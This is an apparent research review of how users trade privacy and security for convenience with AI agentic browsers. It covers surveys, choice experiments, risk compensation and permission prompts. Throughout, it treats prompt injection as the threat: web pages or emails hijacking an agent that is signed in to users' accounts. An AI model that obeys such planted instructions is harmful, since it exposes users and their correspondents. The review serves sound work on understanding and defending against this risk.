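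All but 3 percent of participants shared more data than a task required at least once. Some of this sharing was reasonable given what they believed. When participants wrongly thought a piece of data was necessary, they shared it about 78 percent of the time. But they also shared data about 38 percent of the time when they had correctly judged it unnecessary.

These percentages don't predict real behaviour well, because the participants were sharing data in an imaginary situation and the researchers decided what each task required. The difference between the percentages is more useful, because it suggests that explaining what a task needs would prevent a lot of over-sharing, but that many people would still hand over data they knew the agent didn't need.

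### Unaware, willing or resigned

People who sign an agent in to all their accounts may not know about the risk, may know about it and think it worth taking, or may dislike it but feel they have no choice. Surveys often merge these groups by counting everyone who uses a product as having accepted its risks. Only people who understand the risk, could realistically avoid it and still choose to take it have given informed consent.

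Many chatbot users don't know how their data can be used. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, screened 3,270 UK adults in June and July 2024 and questioned 906 who used a chatbot at least once a week. About 54 percent did not know whether their data could be used to improve a model, and only 14 percent knew they could opt out.

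Some of these people had already created the conditions for a prompt injection. Among those who used a chatbot at work, 12 percent had both given it material they hadn't written and connected it to another program, such as their email or calendar. For leisure use, the figure was 8 percent. The survey predates today's agentic browsers, and awareness may have improved since. People who know that a company trains models on their messages also may not know that a web page can hijack their agent.

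In their 2015 report, *The Tradeoff Fallacy*, Turow and colleagues found that people who knew more about how marketers use personal data were more likely to accept a discount in exchange for it. They may have decided the discount was worth giving up the data, but the report favours resignation as the explanation. Someone who knows how much data companies already have may see little point in refusing to give them more. People might accept the discount for either reason, so researchers have to ask them why they did.

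The groups can also overlap. *Americans Can't Consent to Companies' Use of Their Data* (Turow, Lelkes and colleagues, 2023) reports that Americans admit they don't understand what companies do with their data and also say they are helpless to control it. Better information would help these people understand what happens to their data, but it wouldn't give them a way to control it.

For *PrivWeb* (2025), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues interviewed 15 Chinese users of agents that operate a screen or a browser, such as OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use. Many had no clear idea what data the agents collected. One said they would never read the documentation because they lacked the time and expertise to judge it. Another described how an attacker who gained control of the browser could get into the user's email. That person kept using agents but installed them in a sandbox, an isolated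 environment that limits what a program can reach. A third felt they had little choice about what the agent did.

Fourteen of the 15 interviewees were men and 11 had a master's degree or a doctorate, so the interviews can't show how common each attitude is among ordinary users. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) watched a slightly broader group of 31 newcomers try Operator and another agent, Manus. The participants were generally impressed, but the agents communicated an overwhelming amount. People faced with that much to read could easily tire before they learned what the risks were.

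None of these studies surveyed a representative sample of people who use agentic browsers, so they provide no reliable estimate of how many users have heard of prompt injection, which accounts they connect, or why they keep using the browsers or stop. In a good survey, researchers would first ask people what they think could go wrong, without mentioning prompt injection, since naming the risk would tell them about it. They would then explain the risk and ask whether people would accept a slower but safer mode, and whether they feel free to stop using the agent.

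The answer to that last question may differ between home and work. Anyone who dislikes the risk at home can still use an ordinary browser, so resignation is harder to justify than with data collection, which is difficult to escape. Employees may have less freedom. One practitioner, who knew that checking was an option, told Salerno and colleagues that with three hours left to deliver some work, "I'm not going to read anything".

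### What stated concern can't show about behaviour

Most of these studies recruited people who already use AI, so they missed anyone whose concern had kept them away. Suppose 100 people try an agentic browser, 50 of them are worried about it, and 30 of those 50 stop using it. A later survey of the remaining 70 users will find 20 worried people. Most of the worried people left, but someone reading the survey might conclude that worried people tend to keep using the browser.

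Concern can also affect how people use a product without affecting whether they use it. In the study by Wu and colleagues, participants who named travel as a privacy concern chose "always share" for 20 percent of travel data, compared with 36 percent among all participants. For financial data, the figure was 22 percent both among participants who named finance as a concern and among all participants, perhaps because most people are careful with financial data whether or not they name it as a concern. A general question about privacy would not have revealed either result.

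People's accounts of their own attention are unreliable too. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 70 percent said they paid close attention to permissions, but only 48 percent said they read the requests carefully. It's hard to see how someone could pay close attention without reading carefully. Neither answer measures how many harmful requests they would catch. Logs of what users approve are better evidence of how readily they say yes.

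Finally, a worried person may not be willing to give up anything for protection. Wheeler and colleagues asked what people would pay to have a task automated. Among answers above zero, each extra point of privacy concern was associated with a one-time price about 8 percent higher. Perhaps people who take a task seriously both worry about it more and value help with it more. To find out what they would give up to make the service safer, researchers have to offer them a choice between safety and something else they value.

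## Choice experiments: what people give up for a small benefit

In December 2000, 206 volunteers at Humboldt University in Berlin shopped for a camera or a winter jacket in an experimental online store. They first filled in a questionnaire that included questions about privacy. An animated shopping assistant called Luci then recommended products based on their answers to a long series of questions. Some questions were about the product, such as how strong a zoom the shopper wanted, and others were about the shopper, such as how photogenic or conceited they thought they were. Shoppers could press a "no answer" button for any question.

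Spiekermann, Grossklags and Berendt (2001), in *E-privacy in 2nd Generation E-Commerce*, analysed 171 of these shopping trips. Most participants had said that privacy was important to them, but they answered a majority of Luci's questions, even highly personal ones. Each participant had signed one of two privacy statements. One listed their rights under EU law, while the other said that their data would go to an anonymous organisation and that the researchers didn't know how it would use the data. Which statement participants signed had no effect on how much they disclosed.

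The participants did have reasons to answer, since Luci's recommendations depended on the answers and the researchers had asked everyone to be truthful. Many of the questions were also harmless. In an earlier test, people rated only 32 percent of the camera questions and 39 percent of the jacket questions as relatively illegitimate. Someone who doesn't want a company to have their address may not mind telling it their taste in jackets.

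In *The Privacy Paradox* (2007), Patricia Norberg, Daniel Horne and David Horne asked people which personal details they would be willing to disclose and later had someone request the same details. People disclosed more than they had said they would.

### Small rewards and small obstacles

Other researchers have varied the reward or the effort involved. *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture* (Athey, Catalini and colleagues, 2026; first circulated in 2017) reports on an experiment built into MIT's launch of a digital wallet for thousands of its students. Students gave up private data easily for convenience or a small incentive. Reassuring information that had nothing to do with the risk also swayed them. Changing the order of the wallets on the screen affected which one they adopted, often against their stated preferences. Telling them more about the privacy trade-offs didn't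 help.

A small incentive also sharply reduced the share of students who protected their friends' privacy. Users of an agentic browser can likewise compromise other people's privacy, because their inboxes contain emails from people who never agreed to let an agent read them.

Small obstacles have a similar effect on people's choices on cookie banners, the notices that ask visitors whether a website may track them. In *Designing Consent*, a 2025 field experiment, people accepted all cookies more than half the time when the banner didn't push them either way. Putting an option behind extra clicks strongly shifted people towards whatever was easier to reach. Many closed the banner without making a choice.

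It is hard to say what privacy is worth to people if a few clicks can change what they choose. Acquisti, John and Loewenstein (2013) tested this in *What Is Privacy Worth?* by offering 349 women at a shopping mall near Pittsburgh a gift card in return for a short survey. A $10 card was anonymous, but with a $12 card the researchers could link purchases to the shopper's name. Some women received one card and could swap it for the other, while others chose between the two.

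| How the shopper got the choice | Shoppers | Ended up with the anonymous card |
|---|---|---|
| Held the $10 anonymous card and could swap | 71 | 52.1% |
| Chose freely, with the $10 card listed first | 83 | 42.2% |
| Chose freely, with the $12 card listed first | 60 | 26.7% |
| Held the $12 trackable card and could swap | 62 | 9.7% |

Every woman in the table had to decide whether anonymity was worth $2. More than half of those who started with the anonymous card kept it, but fewer than one in ten of those who started with the other card gave up $2 to get it. Effort can't explain the difference, because swapping only meant dropping one card into a bin and taking another from the bin beside it. Confusion doesn't explain it either, because 95.7 percent of a fifth group chose the anonymous card when it was also the more valuable one.

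*The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (Cofone, 2026) describes a survey with a similar result. Most people in one group wouldn't pay a dollar to avoid adverts based on their online behaviour, and most in another wouldn't accept a dollar to allow them. A company could cite the first group as proof that its customers don't care about privacy, and a campaigner could cite the second as proof that they do.

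### Paying people to run an unknown program

In these experiments, people risked only some personal information, but Christin, Egelman and colleagues (2011) paid people to put their whole computer at risk. Their experiment, reported in *It's All About The Benjamins*, is therefore the closest older parallel to installing an agentic browser.

In September 2010 the researchers posted a job on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for small payments. The job offered workers a way to "get paid to do nothing". They had to download a program and leave it running for an hour. The instructions didn't explain what the program did, and said it belonged to the "CMU Distributed Computing Project", which didn't exist. Workers clicked through a consent form for a research study, but the program came from a privately registered website with no visible link to a university. A criminal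 could have posted the same job. The program actually ran a timer and collected some information about the computer, such as which other programs were running.

The researchers reposted the job every week for five weeks and raised the payment each time.

| Payment | Viewed the job | Downloaded the program | Ran it | Share of viewers who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.01 | 291 | 141 | 64 | 22% |
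| $0.05 | 272 | 135 | 60 | 22% |
| $0.10 | 363 | 190 | 73 | 20% |
| $0.50 | 823 | 510 | 294 | 36% |
| $1.00 | 1,105 | 738 | 474 | 43% |

Half of the downloads were of a version that requested administrator access, which lets a program change almost anything on a computer. Newer versions of Windows showed a warning that asked the user to approve this access. The warning had no detectable effect on whether people ran the program. Of the 965 people who ran it, the researchers could confirm only 17 who did so in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that would have contained most of any damage. Some of those 17 may have been Mac or Linux users who needed a way to run Windows.

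The researchers surveyed 513 of the workers afterwards, and about 70 percent understood that it was dangerous to run unknown programs. On a five-point scale, workers who had earned 50 cents or a dollar rated the danger at 2.92 on average, compared with 2.43 among those who had earned less. The better-paid workers were also more likely to have an up-to-date version of Windows. Christin and colleagues conclude that the higher payments attracted more careful people, who had ignored the job when it paid a few cents.

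This is probably right, although the researchers changed the payment from week to week instead of assigning payments at random, so other differences between the weeks could have contributed. Their broader conclusion, that users attach no significant economic value to the security of their computers, is too strong. Even when the payment was a dollar, 57 percent of the people who viewed the job didn't run the program. Some may have lost interest or lacked a suitable computer, but others may have refused because of the risk.

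The people who accepted may also have thought the risk was small. Under the rule B > p × L + c, a worker who accepts a dollar must expect to lose less than a dollar on average. If an infected computer would cost them $2,000, accepting makes sense as long as they put the chance of infection below 1 in 2,000. That belief isn't absurd for a job on a well-known website. But for a payment of one cent, the chance would have to be below 1 in 200,000. It's hard to believe anyone had grounds for such confidence, so those workers may not have thought about the odds at all.

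Any confidence they had was based on poor evidence. On forums where workers discuss jobs, people rated this one as legitimate because it paid on time and antivirus software didn't flag it, but a competent criminal could have arranged both. The researchers also suggest that security software gave people a false sense of safety, because 17.6 percent of computers with it were infected with malware, compared with 11.6 percent of those without. But people may also install security software after an infection, and some malware pretends to be security software.

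Someone who installs an agentic browser likewise gives broad access to software they can't inspect. They have better reasons to trust it, since it comes from a well-known company, and it offers much more than a dollar. But while the workers had to judge whether the program's author was honest, a browser user also has to worry about whoever wrote each page and email the agent reads.

### What one choice can reveal

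Daniel Solove, a law professor, argued in *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox* (2021) that it is a mistake to infer a general attitude from the particular decisions people make in experiments like these. By this reasoning, a shopper who lets researchers see how she spends $12 has made a decision about those researchers and those purchases. She may still care a great deal about her medical records or what her employer can see.

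Solove's argument is a good answer to the claim that people don't value privacy. It also applies to Christin and colleagues' experiment, since agreeing to run one program for one hour reveals little about how someone would protect their bank account. It works less well against the gift-card experiment, where the purchases, the researchers and the price were the same for everyone, but shoppers' choices still depended on which card they happened to be holding. People whose preferences change so easily may not place a settled value on privacy even in one context.

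People sometimes pay for privacy when they can easily see what they are getting. Acquisti and colleagues summarise an experiment by Tsai, Egelman, Cranor and Acquisti (2011), in which participants bought both sensitive and ordinary products from online shops. Participants paid moderately more to buy from shops with better privacy protection when information about that protection was prominent, but not otherwise. A later field study in Europe replicated the first result.

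This seems to contradict the experiments in Berlin and at MIT, where information made little difference. The kind of information may explain the discrepancy. A prominent comparison lets a shopper easily choose between shops, whereas a privacy statement describes a single service and leaves the reader to work out what to do.

Larger surveys also weaken the case for the paradox. Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, find a modest link between people's concern about privacy and what they do. *A longitudinal analysis of the privacy paradox* (Dienlin, Masur and Trepte, 2023) surveyed the same people repeatedly and found that those who were more concerned than others shared slightly less information.

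Worry can be modestly linked to sharing less data even when many worried people still share theirs. Suppose 60 of 100 unworried people share something, and 50 of 100 worried people do. The correlation between worry and sharing is then about −0.1. From the same data, one researcher could report that worry predicts behaviour, and another could report that it failed to stop half of the people who felt it.

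### Temptation, uncertainty or just getting it over with

People who act against their stated concerns may be giving in to temptation, or they may not know how risky their choice is. Cofone tried to distinguish these explanations in an online survey of 357 people. Participants could have a $7 Starbucks voucher if they let a website publish their name and favourite drink, or a $5 voucher if they didn't. They could choose immediately or wait a week for more information about the website. All the vouchers arrived on the same date, so nobody got a reward sooner by choosing early.

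One group could wait for free. In a second group, waiting reduced the value of either voucher by a dollar, and in a third, choosing immediately reduced it by a dollar. Someone afraid of giving in to temptation should pay the dollar to commit to the private voucher at once, while someone unsure about the risk should pay to wait for information.

The share of people who waited fell from 21.8 percent when waiting was free to 14.4 percent when it cost a dollar. The share who chose the private voucher immediately fell further, from 25.2 percent to 10.0 percent, when that choice cost a dollar. Cofone concludes that uncertainty about the risk, rather than temptation, drives people's privacy decisions, so the privacy paradox is not a paradox.

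The evidence for this is thin. Only 17 of 118 people paid to wait, not many more than the 12 of 120 who paid to commit to privacy. More strangely, 35 people in the third group gave up a dollar to choose immediately, and chose the voucher that published their name. They could have chosen the same voucher later, received it on the same date, and kept the dollar, so neither waiting for information nor avoiding temptation explains their choice. They may have misunderstood the offer, but it seems likely that many gave up the dollar just to avoid dealing with another email.

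People also sometimes choose not to find out whether a benefit requires giving up their privacy. Svirsky (2025) had people choose between a 50-cent bonus and no bonus, and told them that one of the two options would give away their Facebook profile. They could click a button to find out which one, instantly and for free. But 56 percent didn't click, and only 40 percent kept their profile private. When people could see the trade-off, they had been willing to give up nearly an hour's wages for the same privacy.

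Such people could truthfully say afterwards that they hadn't known what they were giving away. Better information would have protected them only if they couldn't avoid seeing it. Christin and colleagues mention a similar result from an earlier laboratory study, in which most participants installed software that came with spyware and showed regret only after the researchers explained the spyware much more explicitly.

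### What people would let an agent disclose

Researchers have begun to study similar choices when an AI agent shares the information. In *It's My Agent, Not Me*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 169 people in the US to judge messages in situations where sharing would normally break a privacy norm, such as telling a mutual friend about someone's recent trauma. Each situation had nine versions of the message, which varied in detail and in how clearly they identified the person. One version said that "a friend of mine" was settling into a healthier routine, while another named Emily, the park where she jogged and the place where she attended a support meeting.

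Some participants imagined that a person had written the message, and others that an AI agent had sent it automatically. Participants also took the role of the sender, the recipient or the person the message was about.

Having an agent share the information didn't significantly reduce how many messages people accepted overall, but it did make them less willing to accept messages that identified someone. When people imagined sharing information about themselves, acceptance of messages that named them without going into great detail was about 24 percentage points lower when an agent did the sharing. Recipients of other people's secrets, however, were more willing to accept a detailed message when an agent sent it, as long as it didn't reveal who it was about.

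General attitudes were a poor guide to these judgements. People with a greater need for privacy didn't accept significantly fewer messages overall, although they were more sensitive to names and other identifying details. On average, 36 percent of a person's judgements also differed from one situation to the next. People rejected all nine versions of a message in only 13 percent of cases. Guo and colleagues therefore warn against letting an agent use a general profile of its user to decide what to share.

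These judgements were all hypothetical, and the researchers had highlighted the identifying details, which a user reviewing an agent's draft would have to spot unaided. Guo and colleagues cite a study by Zhang, Guo and Li in which people reviewed an agent's messages. Users with positive attitudes to AI failed to notice harmful disclosures, or accepted them because the message was more detailed and useful. Users who did notice an inappropriate disclosure trusted the agent less and became more careful. An agent that makes no obvious mistakes may therefore get less scrutiny than it should.

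### From sharing data to risking an attack

These comparisons are limited because choosing whether to share data differs from making a choice about security. The women with gift cards knew who would receive their data and that using the trackable card would transfer it, so they only had to decide how much they minded. When someone signs an agent in to their email, probably nothing bad will happen, but an attacker could cause harm, and the user can't know the odds beforehand.

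The odds can also change with what other people choose. If millions of people connect agents to their inboxes, attackers have more reason to plant instructions in emails. An anonymous attacker has no customers or reputation to lose by misusing data, unlike a company that collects it. Giving up $2 for the anonymous gift card guaranteed that a shopper's name stayed separate from her purchases, whereas a browser's safer mode may only reduce the risk by an amount nobody can state precisely.

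Some of these experiments could exaggerate how careless people will be with an agent, because people may be more careful with their bank accounts than with a record of what they bought at the mall. But an uncertain harm from an unknown attacker is also easier to ignore than a form that asks for your name, so the experiments could instead understate that carelessness.

With those reservations, the experiments suggest that many people will connect an agentic browser to their accounts for a modest benefit. In the earlier example, each task saved the user about $1.67 worth of time. That is more than the highest payment in Christin's experiment, although a dollar bought more in 2010, especially for the 40 percent of surveyed workers who came from India.

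As agents become more useful, people who are more cautious will start using them, just as better pay attracted workers who saw more danger in unknown programs. A survey might then find that the average user has become more worried about security, even though nobody has changed their mind. That finding would not be evidence that users had learned to be careful, or that their worry had no effect.

The default setting will probably matter a great deal. If an agent has no access to email until the user grants it, more people are likely to keep it out of their inbox than would revoke access it had from the start. The gift card experiment suggests that this could happen even when changing the setting takes almost no effort, but it can't show how large the difference would be for an agent that becomes much less useful without email.

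An explanation of prompt injection behind a "learn more" link is unlikely to change much, since many people won't click it. A simple security rating shown beside each browser when people choose one might do better. The ratings would first have to be comparable, and the major AI companies don't yet measure the problem in the same way.

None of these experiments had people choose between a faster and a safer mode in a real agentic browser, so we don't know how large these effects would be there. Simulating users with language models isn't yet a reliable alternative, though it would be cheap. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes*, tested whether twelve models could reproduce the results of earlier studies of people, including the gift-card experiment. On a scale where 100 meant a perfect match, the models averaged between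 50 and 64, and newer and larger models weren't consistently better.

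## Studies of whether protection makes people take more risk

If a vendor makes its agent much harder to hijack, users might connect accounts they had previously kept away from it. Researchers have mostly looked for such risk compensation on roads, with conflicting results. *Risk Homeostasis in Information Security* (Renaud and Warkentin, 2017) describes an experiment by Streff and Geller in which people who had first driven without a seat belt drove faster once they wore one. But a similar experiment that compared separate groups with and without belts found no difference. People may react more to an increase in safety than to how safe they already are, in which case a new defence would affect a browser's existing users more than newcomers.

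Drivers can also become less careful over time. In a four-week trial by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and MIT, drivers using a system that steered and controlled the car's speed showed more signs of disengagement, such as taking both hands off the wheel, at the end than at the start. The trial followed the same drivers throughout, so the change can't be due to inattentive people choosing cars with more automation. But the drivers may have got used to the system without deciding to take more risk.

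### Antivirus software and risky habits

In *Risk Compensation in Home-User Computer Security Behavior* (2016), Pearman, Kumar and colleagues looked at whether having antivirus software leads people to take more risks. They observed more than 200 Windows users for over a year and surveyed 114 of them, along with 135 Mechanical Turk workers.

People with antivirus software were more likely to have turned off operating system updates completely, and more likely to say they delayed or declined software updates, but neither difference was statistically significant. The only significant difference was that people with antivirus software were more likely to have had a virus, perhaps because they installed the software after an infection.

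Pearman and colleagues read some written answers as suggesting risk compensation. One person liked to "poke around on the Internet" and needed something to clean up afterwards. Another had to visit many untrusted websites for work and felt antivirus software was required. But both answers also fit selection, in which people who already take more risks are more likely to get protection. Neither person said they would browse more carefully without the software. The researchers described their data as preliminary and called for larger samples.

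Selection can make a useful product look harmful. Suppose 500 of 1,000 people have risky habits and a 20 percent chance of an infection each year, while the other 500 are careful and have a 5 percent chance. If 400 of the risk-takers and 200 of the careful people buy antivirus software that prevents a fifth of infections, about 12 percent of buyers will still get an infection, compared with about 9 percent of everyone else, even though the software works and nobody has changed their behaviour. This could explain the higher infection rate that Christin and colleagues found on computers with security software.

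*The Case against Commercial Antivirus Software* (Jardine, 2020) found, in a survey of 1,072 people, that users of commercial antivirus software were significantly more likely than nonusers to report a security incident in the past year. The difference remained after Jardine adjusted statistically for the possibility that incidents lead people to buy the software, and for differences in what people know about incidents.

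In a second result, nonusers of antivirus software who saw various email habits as riskier were somewhat less likely to report an incident, but antivirus users who saw them as riskier were not. The users may have relied on the software instead of acting on their worries. Selection would explain why users have more incidents overall, but it alone wouldn't obviously explain why worry made no difference to them. However, some users may have been worried because they had recently had an incident.

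The disadvantage of using antivirus software shrank by about 7 percentage points per year of use, and after five years Jardine could no longer distinguish users from nonusers. We would expect this pattern if people eventually took just enough extra risk to cancel out the protection, but also if the software did very little or if people who kept having incidents stopped using it. Jardine's survey is better evidence for risk compensation than Pearman's, but it relies on people's own reports and on a correction that may not remove all of the selection bias.

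### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Renaud and Warkentin concluded that nobody had produced compelling evidence for Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis. They could not think of an experiment that would isolate the effect both realistically and ethically. A realistic test would put people's own computers and data in danger, whereas a test with nothing at stake might only show how people try to win a game. People also find it hard to keep a risk at a target level if they can't judge it, and few can judge the risk of a cyberattack. Participants may also behave well just because researchers are watching, since everyone knows which security habits count as good.

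These are strong objections to tests of the theory, but a vendor can find out whether a new defence changes what users do without knowing anyone's target. It could give the defence to all its existing users and tell a randomly chosen half about it, so nobody would lose protection or be told anything false. Over the next several months, it could compare how many accounts each group connected and which tasks they delegated. It could also present harmless test actions that users ought to refuse, to see whether those who knew about the defence checked less carefully.

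Random assignment would rule out selection, because both groups should have about the same share of risk-takers. If the informed group connected more accounts, the announcement must have caused the difference. If a vendor instead offered an optional "protected mode" and compared people who chose it with people who didn't, the comparison would have the same problem as the antivirus studies.

Suppose 30 percent of users would normally connect their email and the announcement raised this to 33 percent. The experiment would need about 3,800 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Pearman's sample was far too small for that, but a popular browser has more than enough users.

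### Feeling in control

Privacy experiments have avoided selection bias by assigning people to different conditions. *Misplaced Confidences* (Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein, 2013) reports three experiments with university students that tested whether people disclose more when they feel more in control of their information.

In the first experiment, 132 students answered questions for what they believed was a new campus networking site. The researchers told one group that the site would publish everyone's profile, and the other that it would publish a randomly chosen half. Students in the second group were half as likely to have their answers made public, but they answered only 61.5 percent of the intrusive questions, compared with 80.8 percent in the first group. Leaving publication to chance apparently made students feel less in control, and therefore more cautious.

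The second group also had less to gain from a profile that was less likely to be published, which could have made them less willing to put in effort. To check, the researchers counted the words in answers to open-ended questions, which took more effort to answer, and found no significant difference between the groups.

The second experiment, with 200 students, made the audience riskier by telling some of them that faculty members would also be able to see the site. This made students answer fewer intrusive questions when publication was uncertain, but had a smaller effect when it was certain. Feeling in control of whether to publish seems to have distracted them from who would read their answers.

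In the third experiment, 134 students answered questions about behaviour such as stealing and drug use. Some students read that answering a question gave the researchers permission to publish the answer. Others could tick a box to give permission, either once for the whole survey or separately for each question. Students with a box revealed more for publication than those without one, and those with a box for every question revealed the most. Everyone who was offered a single box ticked it. Some of these students could also choose to publish their gender, age and country of birth, and all of them agreed to publish all three, which made them much easier to identify.

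These experiments are good evidence that feeling in control can cause people to disclose more. They are less direct evidence of risk compensation, because the researchers changed how much control people felt they had rather than how well protected they were. In the first experiment, the safer group was also more cautious. A detailed page of permission settings in an agentic browser could therefore encourage people to grant more access even if it didn't help the agent resist prompt injection.

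Interviews by Zhang and colleagues suggest that users of these agents equate being able to manage an agent's access with being secure. Many interviewees would also grant access to sensitive information if a task needed it, though they were extremely reluctant to share passwords or identity documents. Withholding passwords may not protect them much in a browser where they are already signed in.

### Early studies with AI systems

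Newer experiments suggest that the design of a control affects whether people become more or less careful. In *Disclose with Care* (Li, Xiao and Li, 2026), a chatbot interviewed 188 people about using AI in job interviews. One group could edit their answers freely afterwards, a second could edit them with an AI system that flagged identifying details, and a third couldn't edit at all. The first two groups knew in advance that they could edit.

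Free editing sometimes led people to add new personal information, while the AI suggestions significantly reduced identifying information. People in all three groups reported a similar sense of control over their privacy, so that feeling doesn't easily explain the difference in what they did. The suggestions probably helped because they pointed out specific risks and made them easy to remove.

A safeguard can also make people less willing to use a product. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, asked 354 people who used chatbots for emotional or social support to consider various privacy controls. Participants thought that requiring a second form of identification at login was about as protective as being able to delete conversations, but it made them less willing to use the chatbot than deletion did. Some objected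 to the extra effort at a time when they would be upset. Participants saw an option to keep conversations out of model training as the least protective control, partly because it alerted them to a risk they hadn't thought about. The chatbots were hypothetical, but the answers are a counterexample to the idea that people always respond to protection by exposing more.

*The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking* (Chen and Zhang, 2025) reports three experiments on automation in general, in which people took fewer risks when a system was more automated but more risks when it was more reliable. More automation reduced people's sense of agency, the feeling that they were causing what happened, while greater reliability increased it. If the same is true of browsers, an agent that acts more independently could make users cautious at first, and an agent that rarely makes mistakes could gradually make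 them bolder.

In *The Mirage of Safety*, Abouzahra (2026) predicts a similar loss of vigilance, the "AI Guard-Down Effect", when people let an AI agent interpret messages for them. Abouzahra has planned experiments to test this but has not reported results. None of this research measured whether people gave an agent more access after its defences against prompt injection improved.

### Which defences users would respond to

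Hedlund's review found that risk compensation happens in some contexts and not in others, according to *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024). The conditions he gives suggest that invisible browser defences are the least likely to cause it. Renaud and Warkentin put antivirus software in that group because it mostly works out of sight.

An automated reviewer that replaces confirmation prompts is easier to notice, but it also gives people another reason to delegate more, because each task takes less of their attention. Some of the extra use would therefore happen even if nobody felt safer. To separate the effect of convenience from the effect of feeling safer, a vendor could remove the same number of prompts for everyone and tell only some users that the reviewer also makes the agent safer.

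The protection must also matter to the user personally. Renaud and Warkentin cite a study by Egelman and Schechter in which people ignored warnings on a researcher's laptop and explained that their own devices weren't at risk. Employees may feel the same way about an agent in a work account. But their employer can decide which accounts the agent may open, which leaves them little freedom to take on more risk.

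### How much extra use would cancel a better defence

Return to the invented user who gives an agent 20 tasks a week, or 1,040 a year, and suppose that one task in a hundred encounters an attack. If 0.1 percent of those attacks succeed and each success costs $2,000, the expected loss for a year is

1,040 × 1/100 × 1/1,000 × $2,000 = $20.80

A new defence cuts the attack success rate tenfold, to 0.01 percent. The other three numbers in the calculation would together have to grow tenfold to cancel the gain.

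| What the user does after the defence improves | Tasks per week | Tasks that encounter an attack | Loss if one succeeds | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing different | 20 | 1 in 100 | $2,000 | $2.08 |
| Doubles the tasks and the money at stake | 40 | 1 in 100 | $4,000 | $8.32 |
| Also lets the agent read riskier content | 40 | 1 in 40 | $4,000 | $20.80 |
| Only delegates more tasks | 200 | 1 in 100 | $2,000 | $20.80 |
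| Only connects more valuable accounts | 20 | 1 in 100 | $20,000 | $20.80 |

Extra tasks alone are unlikely to cancel the gain. At 5 minutes saved per task, 200 tasks a week would save almost 17 hours, and few people have that many to hand over. Extra access could cancel it much more easily, because connecting one savings account might raise the possible loss tenfold. A combination of smaller changes would also be enough. Someone who starts letting the agent answer email may give it more tasks, more valuable information and more messages from strangers at once.

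The extra use may still be worthwhile for the user, since 40 tasks a week would save about $3,467 worth of time a year with the same expected loss as before. But the people who write to that user would share the risk without saving any time.

A vendor that counted only hijackings could also overestimate how much its defence had helped. Before the defence, its 10 million users would have had 104,000 hijackings a year. If they all responded as in the third row of the table, they would have 52,000, but each would cost twice as much, so total losses would still be $208 million.

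People might also give a tool broad access because it is meant to protect them. *From Fragmentation to Integration* (2026) reports that several participants implicitly suggested giving an AI agent access to everything so it could manage their privacy. Some also worried that one wrong action could then affect many linked accounts.

Developers may offset some of the added safety by letting agents take more risk. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) argues that if a system can cheaply undo an agent's mistakes, developers may be tempted to let the agent guess more often so that it interrupts users less. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, but it would apply to a browser vendor that responded to a better defence by removing prompts or giving the agent more access by default. Users could then be more exposed without choosing to take more risk.

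## Experiments and field data on browser warnings and permission prompts

Browsers and phones prompted people to approve risky steps long before AI agents existed. In 2011, for example, Android phones showed a permission screen whenever someone installed an app. It listed what the app could do, such as read text messages or use the internet, and the user had to accept the whole list or cancel the installation.

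In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues studied whether users read the list of permissions an app requests. They surveyed 308 Android users and watched 25 others install apps on their own phones. They asked the 25 to find an app for shopping coupons, without mentioning security. Of the 24 who had installed apps unaided before, only four looked at the permissions. Ten knew the list was there but didn't look, including three who said they used to read it. The other ten had never noticed it. About 90 percent of apps came with such a list, so people had many occasions to skip it.

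Few people understood the permissions either. The survey asked each person what three permissions allowed an app to do, and only 8 of 302 people got all three right. The marking was strict, since an answer had to include every correct option and no wrong ones, and about half of all answers included at least one correct option. But only nine of the 25 participants correctly said whether an app they already used could send text messages without their knowledge, which was no better than guessing.

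People may also have overstated their caution. In the survey, 57 percent said they had decided against an app because of its permissions, but when interviewers asked for details, only 5 of 25 people could describe a time they had done so. Two of those five could explain few or none of the permissions on one of their own apps, so they may not have understood the permissions they refused.

Another group of five participants knew about the permissions and understood them fairly well. Felt and colleagues suggested that such people could protect everyone else by writing reviews of suspicious apps. That wouldn't work for an agent's confirmation prompts, because each one concerns a single user's task and nobody else sees it.

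### Acceptance by habit

People can also carry a habit from one dialog to a similar-looking one. In *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) tested twelve versions of a consent dialog on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. People were less likely to agree if the dialog asked politely or if its buttons made clear that agreement was voluntary. They were more likely to agree if it looked like a software licence, which people usually have to accept before they can use a program.

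Böhme and Köpsell concluded that years of compulsory licence agreements had probably taught people to accept anything similar without thinking. Indifference to privacy is a less likely explanation, since these users had chosen to use a privacy tool.

If habits spread in this way, an unnecessary prompt in one program makes people less careful in others. Böhme and Grossklags (2011), in *The security cost of cheap user interaction*, called this a negative externality, a harm that falls on others. A developer who adds a needless prompt uses up attention that users could have given to other developers' warnings.

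### Warnings that most people obeyed

*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013), a field study of browser warnings, had much more encouraging results. It covered over 25 million warnings that Chrome and Firefox displayed in spring and early summer 2013 to people who shared usage data with the browsers' makers. Each warning filled the page, and the user could leave or click through to the site. Malware warnings concerned sites that might install harmful software, and certificate warnings appeared when the browser couldn't confirm that it had a secure connection to the right site.

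| Type of warning | Clicked through in Firefox | Clicked through in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

In most earlier laboratory studies, more than half of participants had clicked through certificate warnings. Akhawe and Felt attribute the difference partly to better warnings and partly to the laboratory setting. In one of those studies, over 40 percent of participants said the setting had influenced them, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. Laboratory experiments with AI agents could overstate users' carelessness for the same reason.

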